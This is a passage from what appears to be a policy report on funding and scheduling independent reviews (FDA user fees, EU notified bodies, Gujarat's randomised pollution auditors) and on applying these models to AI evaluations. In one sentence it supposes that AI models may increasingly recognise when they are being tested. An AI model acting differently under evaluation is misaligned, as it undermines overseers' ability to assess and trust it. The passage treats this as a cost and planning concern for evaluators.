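| Expected number of full-fee applications | 66.469 |
| Fee per application | $4,682,003 |
| 80% of the target, from annual product fees | $1,244.83 million |
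| Expected number of annual fees | 2,815 |
| Annual fee per product | $442,213 |

The number of applications is a ten-year average that counts an application without clinical data as half. FDA staff record their time, but the agency uses this to forecast its total workload, not to bill individual companies. If it forecasts a need for more reviewers, it can raise the target for everyone, though it saw no need to for 2026.

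The ten-year average was probably too high for 2026. The FDA received the equivalent of about 80 full-fee applications in some earlier years, but only 45 to 53 in each of the three years to 2024. If 53.375 arrived in 2026, as in 2024, application fees would bring in about $250 million, $61 million less than planned. The shortfall would be a fifth of the application target but only 4% of the total target, because most fee revenue comes from products already on sale.

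The FDA keeps a reserve for such shortfalls. It has to raise fees if the reserve would fall below 10 weeks of operating costs and lower them if it would exceed 14 weeks. In mid-2025 it expected to end that fiscal year with about $300 million in reserve, enough for just over 10 weeks. The companies as a group therefore bear the risk of a poor forecast, but each pays only a small share, a year or more later.

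Drug companies also benefit when the FDA collects too much. In fiscal year 2017, the agency had to credit earlier excess revenue to the industry, which cut the application fee by more than 14% to $2.04 million, according to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA Fees Forced Down For FY 2017 Due To Refund Provision*. The fee has more than doubled since then. It is fixed for each applicant during the year, but a company planning to apply in five years can't know what it will pay.

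### How short reviews pay for long ones

Suppose the FDA reviews 60 applications, 45 easy ones that cost it $3 million each and 15 hard ones that cost it $9 million each. The total is $270 million, so a fee of $4.5 million per application covers it. Companies pay $1.5 million more than the review costs for each easy application and $4.5 million less for each hard one. In practice, the annual product fees also pay for a large part of every review, so companies with drugs on the market subsidize new applicants.

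A drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell in the United States, so even with a simple application it can't switch to a reviewer who charges by the day, as an AI developer with a short evaluation can. Device companies have some choice, since they can take a 510(k) to a private reviewer accredited by the FDA and pay the agency no fee for it. If the easiest cases went to private reviewers, the average cost of reviewing the rest would rise.

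The FDA charges extra when it can identify a more expensive group of reviews in advance. For example, companies with a voucher for a faster review pay an additional fee to use it. The agency bases that fee on the difference in average cost between fast and standard reviews, according to *Fee Rate for Using a Priority Review Voucher in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

If the FDA turns down an application, the company can answer the objections and resubmit, and it pays no application fee for any further round of review. But if an application is too incomplete to review, the FDA refuses to start on it and refunds only 75% of the fee. At the current rate, the company loses $1.15 million, which gives it a good reason to submit a complete application.

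### Deadlines as performance goals

The FDA's deadlines apply to groups of applications. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the agency first takes 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. It then aims to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six, so a company usually waits 12 months from submission for a standard review and 8 for a priority review. The agency can be late on one application in ten and still meet its goal, which leaves time for unusual applications.

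An "action" can be an approval or a letter listing the problems that prevent approval, and either one meets the FDA's goal. When the company resubmits, a new period of two or six months begins, depending on how much there is to review. In the first round, the FDA approved 76% of the priority applications and 68% of the standard applications filed in fiscal year 2024, according to preliminary figures in the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*.

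The FDA measures device reviews in "FDA days", which exclude the time a company takes to answer a request for more data. The agency aims to decide 90% of premarket approval applications within 180 FDA days, or 320 if it consults an outside panel of experts. If a company takes 200 days to run a further test, the review can last 380 calendar days and still meet the 180-day goal.

This rule assigns each delay to the side that caused it, but it gives a reviewer who is short of time a reason to ask another question. The FDA has therefore also agreed to targets for total time, which includes the company's days. For 510(k)s, the goal is to decide 95% within 90 FDA days, and the target for average total time fell from 128 days to 112 by fiscal year 2025, according to Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*.

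The FDA faces mild consequences when it misses a review goal. The company doesn't get automatic approval, and the FDA lists no refund for lateness. If a 510(k) review passes 100 FDA days, the agency must give the company written feedback and a meeting. It also reports its results to Congress every year and has to explain how it will correct its failures. Companies remember those results when they negotiate the next five-year agreement, which is probably the strongest pressure on the agency to meet its goals.

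The fee buys timely reviews and more FDA reviewers but does not buy approval, the consultant Steven Grossman told BioSpace in *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*.

### Recent performance

The FDA met all ten of its drug review goals for applications it received in fiscal year 2024. It met the deadline for 38 of 40 priority applications for novel drugs and 27 of the 29 standard ones that were due. By September 2025, it was meeting eight of the ten goals for that year's applications, with many reviews still under way.

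The FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026) includes a table of detailed results, as of 30 June 2026, for submissions reviewed without an outside panel, covering premarket approval applications and major changes to approved devices.

| Fiscal year received | Decided | Met the 180-day goal | Average FDA days | Average company days | Average total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
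| 2023 | 69 of 69 | 98.6% | 169 | 129 | 298 |
| 2024 | 63 of 64 | 96.9% | 171 | 149 | 320 |
| 2025 | 73 of 86 | 97.3% | 173 | 67 | 240 |

The averages for 2025 will rise, because the 13 undecided applications have already taken longer than most. The FDA's own time hardly changes from year to year, but the companies' time varies a lot and made up almost half of the total for 2024 applications. The two decisions on 2025 applications that missed the goal took about 256 FDA days on average, 75 more than the limit.

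Approval takes longer than these figures suggest. Devices approved in the first half of 2026 had waited almost 599 days on average, compared with about 402 in 2025, according to calculations by the investment bank BTIG reported in MedTech Dive (2026). Only 23 devices were approved in that period, and a few very slow cases raised the average. The FDA's goal also counts refusals as decisions, and the agency refused 20% of the applications in the 2023 group. A company that was refused on time may still be years from selling its device. The average wait for 510(k) devices was about 156 days, well above the 112-day target, although BTIG and the FDA may count the time differently.

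### Faster reviews since 1992

In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug. The median is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, also says that about 70% of new medicines once reached other countries first, and that about 70% are now approved first in the United States.

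An average and a median aren't directly comparable, but that can't explain a drop this large. Fees paid for more reviewers, and the targets gave the agency a reason to use them. Other changes also contributed. According to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, the average number of approvals with priority review has more than doubled since 1992, and more than one in ten new drugs has been approved on early indirect evidence of benefit.

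The current medians match the deadlines almost exactly, which suggests that reviewers use the time they have. The pattern is clearer for devices. About 60% of the decisions on 2025 applications in the table above took 178 FDA days or more, and nearly all of these came by day 180. Some of those reviews may have been ready earlier, and others may have needed more time.

### Whether deadlines make decisions worse

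In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that, since the 1992 law, drug approvals had clustered in the weeks before deadlines. They also found that, compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. Their odds of later receiving a boxed warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high.

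These estimates were imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8 because they are rare. *How safe are new drugs?*, a study of Canadian withdrawals, cites an American count of 16 withdrawals among 548 new drugs, or 2.9%. With so few cases, moving one or two drugs between the groups can change the result considerably. FDA staff replied to Carpenter and colleagues in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own analysis did not confirm the finding. Carpenter and colleagues stood by their conclusion, and in 2012 Carpenter and three other researchers again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

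Nicholas Downing and colleagues found a similar result in *JAMA* in 2017, using a broader measure of safety problems. They followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them, the FDA later issued a boxed warning or a safety communication, or the product was withdrawn. These events were 1.9 times as frequent for products approved close to the deadline, but less than half as frequent for products whose reviews took under 200 days.

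The second result makes it unlikely that speed alone is the problem. Applications with clear evidence may go through quickly, while difficult ones take all the available time and would have led to more problems under any timetable. None of these studies assigned deadlines at random, so they can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the difficulty of the drug. Even so, the pattern is a good reason to let reviewers extend a deadline when serious questions remain.

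The FDA's proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 would let the agency extend a deadline once if a company responds to faults found during a factory inspection, according to Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The proposal also provides for an outside assessment of first-round reviews.

### What happens when the pool is small

Fixed fees are less stable in the FDA's smaller programs. Fees for biosimilars, which are close copies of biological drugs, rose by 44% in fiscal year 2025 and fell by 18% the next year (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA unveils FY 2026 user fee rates*). They fell by another 6.3% for fiscal year 2027 because the FDA expects to spread the cost over more applications. The yearly fee for factories making certain over-the-counter drugs rose by almost 150% for 2027, from $19,188 to $47,891, although the program's base revenue rose by 11.5% (RAPS, *FDA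 unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*).

Among the drugs and devices the FDA reviews, animal drugs are closest in number to AI models. The FDA's *Animal Drug User Fee Rates and Payment Procedures for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) sets an application fee of $621,692 to raise about $6.5 million, which implies roughly ten full-fee applications a year. Losing one application would cut that income by almost 10%. The program can absorb the loss because companies also pay fees for their products, their factories and their role as sponsors.

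### Whether AI evaluations could share a fee

Suppose six AI developers release 30 major models a year and a public body evaluates each one. In the invented example at the start, an evaluation costs $60,000, $80,000 or $180,000, and $90,000 on average, so the expected total is $2.7 million a year. If the lengths of the evaluations are independent, the actual total will be within about $500,000 of that in most years. A reserve of ten weeks' costs, the FDA's minimum, would be $519,000. Such a reserve would therefore cover ordinary overruns for an evaluator doing thirty evaluations a year, but not for one doing three.

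The independence assumption is weak for AI. If a new generation of models more often recognizes that it is being tested, many evaluations will become long at once. If the probability of a long job rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the probabilities of the two shorter jobs fall to 0.3 and 0.2, the average cost rises to $124,000. The total is then $3.72 million, an overrun of about $1 million, or twice the reserve. The body would have to raise the next year's fee by more than a third or shorten the evaluations. A new kind of drug can also surprise the FDA, but it rarely makes most of the year's applications harder to review.

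Collecting most of the money through an annual fee, as the FDA does, would limit the loss of income when releases fall. With the FDA's split of 80% from annual fees and 20% from fees per model, each of the six developers would pay $360,000 a year plus $18,000 per model. If only 15 models arrived, income would fall by 10%. But a developer releasing one model would pay $378,000 for work that costs $90,000, while one releasing ten would pay $540,000 for work that costs $900,000. With only six competitors, those paying more than their work costs would notice. An annual fee based on revenue would be easier to defend than an equal one.

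The FDA also has a standard application, so companies know what evidence to send and the agency can reject an incomplete file before spending much on the review. AI evaluations have no agreed set of tests, and developers give evaluators different kinds of access at different times. An evaluator could still check for completeness first, as the FDA does, by listing what it needs, such as the final checkpoint, the developer's own test results and a working connection to the model, and keeping a quarter of the fee if these don't arrive.

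It could also copy the stopped clock. An evaluator with 20 working days would stop counting when access failed and start again when it returned. This protects the quality of the work only if the release date moves too; otherwise, the pause is only a record of who caused the delay.

The pool also needs a public body that can make everyone pay. That body needs steady funding and staff, which even the FDA can't count on. ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) warns that cuts to the FDA's public funding could force it to return the drug fees. The FDA reports that staff departures and technical faults left its animal drug program without complete performance figures for the last weeks of fiscal year 2025. An AI evaluation body with 20 specialists would be more exposed to staff losses, since losing three of them could delay every review in the queue.

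## Medical-device assessment in the European Union: private assessors paid by manufacturers

The FDA reviews medical devices with its own staff for standard fees, but the European Union leaves most of this work to private organizations called notified bodies. A manufacturer chooses a notified body and pays it directly, much as an AI developer will hire its auditor under the Illinois law. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), a 2017 law that took effect in May 2021, raised the standard for these assessments. Regular surveys since then have measured how long assessments take and what they cost.

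### How a manufacturer hires an assessor

National authorities designate and supervise notified bodies, and experts from the Commission and other EU countries help assess each applicant. A designation lists the kinds of device the body may assess. Illinois doesn't license AI auditors in this way. Most notified bodies are private businesses, even though many devices can't go on sale without their approval (Haltern 2026, *Expert Opinion on Proposed Article 50 MDR of the Commission's Proposal*).

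The law sorts devices into four classes by risk. Makers of most devices in the lowest class can declare compliance themselves. For riskier devices, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, and it can apply to any body whose designation covers the device. Of the 52 bodies designated under the MDR in December 2025, 48 were taking new clients, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute, which surveys them for the Commission. They had 13,619 clients, and about 90% of those whose size the bodies knew were small or medium-sized companies.

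The notified body first audits the manufacturer's quality management system (its procedures for designing, making and monitoring its devices). It also reads the technical documentation, which includes the clinical evidence that a device is safe and works. It reads this documentation for every device in the highest class and most implants in the class below, but only for a sample of the manufacturer's other medium-risk devices. After issuing a certificate, it returns for surveillance audits, some unannounced. A certificate lasts at most five years.

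Notified bodies have to publish lists of their standard fees. These typically combine fixed charges with daily rates for audits and hourly rates for reading documentation, so a manufacturer can't work out its bill from the list without knowing how long the work will take. In an invented example, a body charges €3,000 to examine an application, €3,000 for each audit day and €400 for each hour of reading. With ten audit days and 120 hours of reading, the bill is €81,000. If the reading takes 200 hours, it rises to €113,000, about 40% more.

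### Applications, certificates and waiting times

Few bodies had the new designation when the MDR took effect, which caused a bottleneck. The number designated under the MDR or the parallel law on diagnostic tests rose from 39 in March 2023 to 53 in March 2026, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). The table shows the study's running totals for the MDR.

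| Date | Applications | Certificates | Certificates as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 25% |
| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 | 31% |
| October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 | 37% |
| October 2025 | 33,107 | 17,507 | 53% |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 55% |

The last total for applications is slightly lower because a few bodies changed how they count. The gap of almost 15,000 overstates the backlog, because about 9,700 of the applications were for changes to devices or systems that already had certificates, and others were refused or withdrawn. But one application can lead to several certificates.

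Team-NB, the notified bodies' trade association, counts its members' work separately. Its *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) reports that 41 bodies had received 25,978 applications and issued 13,953 certificates by the end of 2025. They received about 5,000 applications and issued about 4,300 certificates that year, so the gap between the two totals was still growing, but slowly.

Getting a certificate usually takes more than a year. In February 2026, 62% of the bodies that had issued quality-system certificates put the typical time at 13 to 18 months from signing the contract. When the manufacturer also needed a product certificate, 51% of bodies said it took 13 to 18 months and 41% said it took longer.

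Manufacturers report longer waits than notified bodies do. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey of manufacturers, which covers the period to October 2025, 54% of those who gave an answer said getting both certificates took more than 18 months, compared with 36% of notified bodies at that date. The notified bodies were describing their typical case and the manufacturers their own, and manufacturers with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. Most manufacturers also spent at least six months preparing the application, which these figures exclude.

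In 2023, the EU responded to the delays by giving manufacturers of older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class, to obtain certificates under the new rules. A regulator could extend a deadline for AI audits in the same way, but the audits would then cover models that developers had already replaced.

### What a certificate costs

The survey of manufacturers also asked about costs. Between 41 and 54 companies answered each of the questions in the table.

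| | Quality-system certificate | Product certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, average | €88,867 | €194,785 |
| Total cost, median | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| Notified body's fees, average | €56,872 | €83,782 |
| Notified body's fees, median | €32,500 | €50,000 |
| Notified body's fees per year afterwards, average | €29,343 | €26,113 |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few certificates cost far more than the rest. Fees for a product certificate ranged from €1,500 to €455,000. Some of that variation probably arose because companies interpreted the question differently, but a manufacturer with an unusual device can't safely budget from the average.

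Notified bodies' fees make up less than half of the average cost of a product certificate. Companies spent about €2.30 in total for every euro they paid the notified body, compared with $3.35 per dollar of audit fees in the first year of Section 404 audits. A clinical evaluation, the report that assembles the medical evidence, cost about €77,000 on average for a device in the highest class and €33,000 for one in the lower of the two medium classes. It isn't clear whether companies included this cost in their totals.

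The yearly fees for the average product certificate total about €130,000 over its five years, more than the fee for issuing it. An AI developer comparing quotes for a first audit should therefore ask what later audits will cost.

Of the 152 manufacturers in the survey, 73 had stopped supplying at least one device to the EU since 2021, and 46 of these said that a product's revenue didn't justify the cost of getting it approved again. A study by the consultancy EY for the Commission found that more than half of the EU's device companies had reduced their product range, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*.

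The benefit is harder to measure, and the surveys contain no figures on patient harm to compare with the fees. The Commission, which proposed the stricter rules, concluded in its evaluation that they were making devices safer, but at a high and often disproportionate cost.

### Who causes the delays

According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, manufacturers complain that they don't know beforehand what a notified body expects, that the questions vary from one assessment to another, and that repeated rounds of review are expensive. Small companies also say they struggle to find a notified body on reasonable terms.

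Notified bodies reply that the files arrive incomplete. In February 2026, only 14 of the 52 bodies said more than half of the submissions they received were complete. In the December 2025 survey, 48 bodies also said manufacturers asked to postpone sending their technical documentation, and 20 of these said it happened with more than half of the files. Almost all of the 48 said this disrupted their schedules. Yet 80% of the manufacturers in the other survey said they generally met the deadlines agreed with their notified body.

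In a survey that the Commission released in August 2025, the file was with the manufacturer for an average of 58% of the process and with the notified body for 42%, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. In a process of 15.5 months, the middle of the most common range, that is about 9 months with the manufacturer and 6.5 with the notified body.

These figures only partly support the notified bodies. The time a manufacturer takes to answer a question counts as the manufacturer's, even if the question was unclear or unnecessary. The bodies also supply the figures and decide what counts as a complete file. A shortage of assessors seems to explain less than it once did, since the bodies' own lack of resources made up only about 6% of the reasons they gave for refusing applications.

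The same dispute is likely in AI audits, and a contract can settle some of it by requiring both sides to log the date of each request and reply.

### New rules on quotes and deadlines

The Commission published links to the notified bodies' fee lists because the lists had been hard to find. At the time, 49 bodies were designated, and only one, BSI, had also published its lead times, according to Medtech Insight's *European Commission Publishes Links To Notified Bodies' Medtech Fees*. Prices remained hard to compare because most bodies didn't follow the standard template.

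In May 2026 the EU adopted a more demanding rule, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (European Commission, 2026), which specifies what a notified body's quote must contain. The manufacturer first has to describe its devices, sites, staff numbers and suppliers. The quote must estimate the total cost, with separate figures for the quality system and the technical documentation, and include the typical cost of later surveillance. It must also estimate possible extra costs, and may give these as an hourly fee only if the body can't determine in advance how long the activity will take.

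The body must warn the manufacturer before the cost rises more than 10% above the estimate, and explain why. In the invented example, the body would have to give this warning before the €81,000 quote became a bill of more than €89,100, which would take about 20 extra hours of reading. The US nuclear regulator's office waited until a review was 25% over its estimate. The EU rule doesn't limit the increase, so the manufacturer still pays for the overrun.

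The regulation also sets maximum times for each stage:

| Stage | Limit |
|---|---|
| Reviewing the application and signing the contract | 30 days |
| Auditing the quality system | 120 days |
| Assessing a product | 90 days |
| Deciding and issuing the certificate | 20 days |

The body will usually audit the quality system and assess the product in parallel, so the limits add up to 170 days. As with the FDA's device reviews, the clock stops while the manufacturer answers questions. The body can stop it up to four times during the audit and four times during the product assessment, with extra stops in some cases. This limit gives the body a reason to collect its questions instead of sending them one by one. But the body and the manufacturer agree on the length of each stop, and the regulation sets no maximum.

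The limits may therefore shorten the process only modestly. After the contract is signed, the notified body has 140 days, or about 4.6 months, compared with the 6.5 months estimated above. If manufacturers still took 9 months, the total would fall from 15.5 months to 13.6. A body that runs out of time must continue until it reaches a decision, and can't refuse a certificate just because the deadline has passed.

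The new rules on quotes and time limits will apply to contracts signed from 25 February 2027. Notified bodies will also have to publish yearly reports from 2028. The European Commission's final draft of April 2026 requires the reports to give the share of assessments finished on time, the median duration and the median total fee. The reports are probably the most useful part of the rules for anyone setting up a market in AI audits, because manufacturers will be able to see what assessments cost instead of comparing hourly rates. In AI, confidentiality clauses in evaluators' contracts currently make it impossible to see this.

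### The proposal to revise the law

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would give notified bodies and manufacturers a legal basis for structured dialogue, meaning discussions under a documented procedure before and after the application. A manufacturer could use these discussions to find out what evidence the notified body expects before paying for a study. The national authority would also act as an ombudsperson in disputes between manufacturers and notified bodies.

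Other changes would reduce the work. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and periodic reviews proportionate to the risk would replace renewal. For medium-risk devices, the notified body would examine the documentation of one representative device per group, or even one for a manufacturer's entire range. It could audit remotely and, if there were no safety problems, only every two years. The Commission estimates that the measures together would save more than €3 billion a year.

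The proposal would also require notified bodies to reduce their fees by at least 50% for micro-enterprises (fewer than 10 employees) and at least 25% for small enterprises (fewer than 50). Fees for assessing devices for rare conditions would also be reduced by 50%. Micro and small enterprises could delay payment until the assessment was finished. The Commission could set the structure and level of fees, and national authorities could order a notified body to accept an application where public health justified it.

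These reductions would be expensive for the notified bodies because so many of their clients are small. Among the clients whose size the bodies knew, about 19% were micro-enterprises and 41% were small. The Commission found that large manufacturers paid 165% more than smaller ones for their latest certificate. If that difference held across all clients, the reductions would cut the bodies' fee income by about 17%. To recover the loss, they would have to charge medium-sized and large clients about a third more. Technology Industries of Finland's *Extensive Proposal to Amend Medical Device Regulations* warns that the financial strain could concentrate the work in a few large bodies, which could affect prices and availability.

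Haltern argues that the reductions, the delayed payments and the power to compel acceptance would together violate the notified bodies' freedom to conduct a business. EU law also gives small drug companies lower fees, but a public system covers the cost of those, whereas private notified bodies would have to absorb the cost of these reductions. Haltern suggests public reimbursement or vouchers instead. The opinion was commissioned by TÜV Verband, a German association of testing organizations that includes notified bodies and so has an interest in the conclusion.

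The economic argument is sound even if the legal one fails. A body that received its €80,000 fee only at the end could have to finance more than a year of work, and a start-up might no longer exist to pay. The body would also earn less per hour from small clients, which would give it a reason to assign its most experienced assessors to other clients. A public voucher would avoid both problems, but taxpayers would bear the cost.

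The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee supports simpler rules but wants to keep patient-safety standards. It calls for a 50% reduction for micro and small companies on devices for rare conditions or for children, with safeguards to stop companies passing off general-purpose devices as children's devices. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on a final text.

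### The same system for high-risk AI products

Under the EU's AI Act, notified bodies assess some of the AI systems classed as high-risk. If the AI is part of a product that already needs an outside assessment, such as a lift or a medical device, the notified body for that product also checks the AI against the Act. Developers of most other high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants, do their own assessments, but some biometric systems, such as those that identify people from their faces, may need a notified body. The Commission is responsible for general-purpose models, which notified bodies don't evaluate.

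When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it estimated in its impact assessment that by 2025 complying with the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification would cost the supplier another €3,000 to €7,500.

Those forecasts look low next to what device manufacturers pay. At a hypothetical rate of €400 an hour, €7,500 buys less than 19 hours of an assessor's time. The comparison isn't exact, because the forecast also covers self-assessment and, for products, includes only the extra work on the AI. But the Commission made its forecast before anyone had assessed a system under the Act, much as the SEC did for Section 404.

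The AI Act also requires lower assessment fees for small companies, in proportion to their size, market and other relevant indicators. It doesn't set a percentage, so each notified body has some discretion over the discount. This is less burdensome for the bodies than the reductions proposed for medical devices, but a start-up can't calculate its discount in advance.

The forecasts remain untested in practice. The July 2026 amendments postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

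Medical devices may be removed from the AI Act's high-risk rules before those rules take effect. The Commission proposed this in December 2025, according to Medical Device Network. The Parliament's health committee also wants to end the overlap with the MDR and asks the Commission to write separate rules for medical devices that use AI. Notified bodies would still assess these devices under the MDR, so its time limits and rules on quotes would also apply to the AI inside them.

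## Paying auditors from a common pool: an experiment in Gujarat

A European device maker chooses and pays the body that assesses it, and an AI developer usually does the same. It is hard to tell whether this distorts the findings, because outsiders rarely know what an honest audit would have found. Factory pollution is an exception, because a second person can measure the same chimney again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that used such repeat measurements to test a different way of hiring auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

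### Factories that hired their own auditors

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by requiring polluting factories to have outside audits, in addition to inspections by the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. From 1996 each factory chose and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution and sent the board a yearly report.

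Factories paid auditors barely enough to measure and report pollution satisfactorily, according to Hardik Shah, an administrator at the board who also worked on the study. His comment appears in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), by 3ie, a research funder that supported the experiment. Factories had no reason to pay more for accuracy, and an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer. The board had too few staff to inspect every factory itself.

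Duflo and colleagues found that the system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were usually higher.

### What the experiment changed

The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

Under the new system, the board assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory couldn't choose a lenient one. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. The factories' own payments had often been too low for that. The researchers also had a random 20% of the audits rechecked. In the second year, they paid auditors more for readings that agreed with the rechecks.

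A 20% recheck rate strongly deters an auditor with many customers. If an auditor falsifies ten audits, the chance that at least one is rechecked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to submit a false reading, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the study. The factories they audited cut emissions of air and water pollutants by 28%. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, probably because they had the most to fear once the board received accurate reports.

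The experiment compared the old system with the whole package, so it can't show how much each change contributed or whether a central pool would work on its own. Better pay may have been enough for some auditors to do the measurements properly. Others may have stopped falsifying readings because they no longer needed to please the factory, or because they feared a recheck. The accuracy bonus came later than the other changes, but comparing the two years doesn't isolate its effect, because by the second year the auditors also had a year's experience of the rechecks.

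### What Gujarat adopted

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012, but the changes also needed the High Court's approval and took effect only in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the factory nor the regulator can choose them.

| | Old system | Experiment | Statewide reform of 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
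| Who chose the auditor | The factory | Random assignment | Random assignment by software |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool | The factory, at a set price |
| Independent on-site rechecks | None | 20% of audits | None by 2019 |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year | Not among the approved changes |

In 2019 the board's staff were still checking audit reports themselves instead of sending experts to repeat the measurements. 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain this. The state had cut the board's posts from 728 to 505 in 2018.

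India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined the audit reports of 26 large factories for 2017 to 2019. According to CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, only six of the reports gave the total pollution the factory released, and five of those totals were wrong. Some readings in the reports didn't match the board's inspections or the factories' continuous monitors. The board had not raised the missing totals with the auditors, and it did not publish the reports.

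The state government replied that its limits apply to a pollutant's concentration, not its total amount. Accurate readings taken on different days can also differ, so the mismatches don't prove that auditors lied. But the reform had left out rechecks, which are supposed to investigate such mismatches.

Other states showed interest in Gujarat's system but didn't adopt it. Odisha's pollution board issued an order under which it would pick auditors at random and pay them itself (OSPCB 2017). Larger factories in its medium-pollution category would pay the board 25,000 rupees a year, less than $400 at the time. The order was never put into practice, according to 3ie, and as of 2019 Odisha's factories only had to certify their own compliance.

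### How payment could bias AI audits

The argument about AI is much the same as in Gujarat. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers with the banks that paid credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to be generous, and investors relied on ratings that understated the risk. Brundage and colleagues add that bias toward a paying client can be unconscious.

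OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on the results, and the similar rule in Illinois law, address only part of this problem. An evaluator paid the same fee for a harsh report as for a favorable one can still lose the next contract. The developer's power comes as much from choosing the evaluator as from paying it. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Public vs Private Bodies*, an Oxford study. They expect auditors chosen by the audited company to be lenient so that they are chosen again, and auditors appointed by a public body to compete on quality.

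A company can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. Under Gujarat's reform, too, the factory still pays but can't choose the auditor or bargain over the price.

### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a pool run by a regulator, an industry levy and large business customers as alternatives to payment by the developer, in addition to the philanthropy that already supports evaluators. They don't recommend any of these options because there is little evidence on how well they work, and they call for research.

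An insurer that covers an AI developer loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it has a reason to want an accurate audit. But it only has a reason to care about the losses it would have to pay. Suppose a policy pays at most $100 million, and a $600,000 audit would reduce the chance of a $5 billion accident by half a percentage point. The audit would save the insurer $500,000 on average, which is less than its price, so the insurer wouldn't buy it, even though it would reduce total losses by an average of $25 million.

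Kalkar and colleagues propose the most detailed version of a pool run by a regulator. A law would make companies pay in advance, with higher fees for more complex work. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed fund would choose among them and pay them. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan, and the fund would compare prices only among bids that met its technical and security requirements. The developer could object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications, but could not choose one. A reserve would pay for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

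The proposal uses the US accounting oversight board as one model for collecting the money. That board charges public companies for the supervision it does, but the companies still hire and pay their accounting firms, so it isn't a precedent for paying auditors from a pool. The Gujarat experiment is closer. Several of the proposal's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI and could gain from a mandatory fund.

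An industry body or an independent organization could collect a levy from developers without a new regulator. A rate of 0.1% on developers with combined revenue of $50 billion would raise $50 million a year. At the $464,000 per person that AVERI budgets, that would pay for about 108 people, a large addition to a field of a few hundred. But companies can leave a voluntary scheme. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, through an irrevocable trust that started with $130 million for six years. The trust protects the money already paid in, but the board still depends on Meta for more.

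A bank or hospital that uses an AI model wants to know the model's faults, and a large enough customer can refuse to buy without an audit. But customers may each wait for someone else to pay. If an audit cost $600,000 and was worth $150,000 to each of ten banks, no bank would buy it alone, although it would be worth $1.5 million to them together. The banks would also want to know how the model performs in banking, which is a different question from whether it could help with a cyberattack.

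Philanthropic donors can pay for work that no customer wants, but they also set priorities, and an evaluator they support, such as METR, still depends on the developer for access.

Governments could also pay directly. Stein and colleagues compared nine audit systems, from aviation to accounting, and found that public bodies tend to do more of the work where the potential harm is severe, the risks are uncertain and the information is sensitive. They recommend paying for AI evaluation with a mix of public money and industry fees. Public bodies would help run the most sensitive tests, and private auditors would do the more standard work under public supervision.

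Collecting evidence on a single threat could be expensive, since the study assumes it could take up to a dozen people. At $10,000 per person-week, twelve people working for four weeks would cost $480,000. The comparison describes how these systems divide the work but does not measure which ones are most effective.

### The case for payment by the developer

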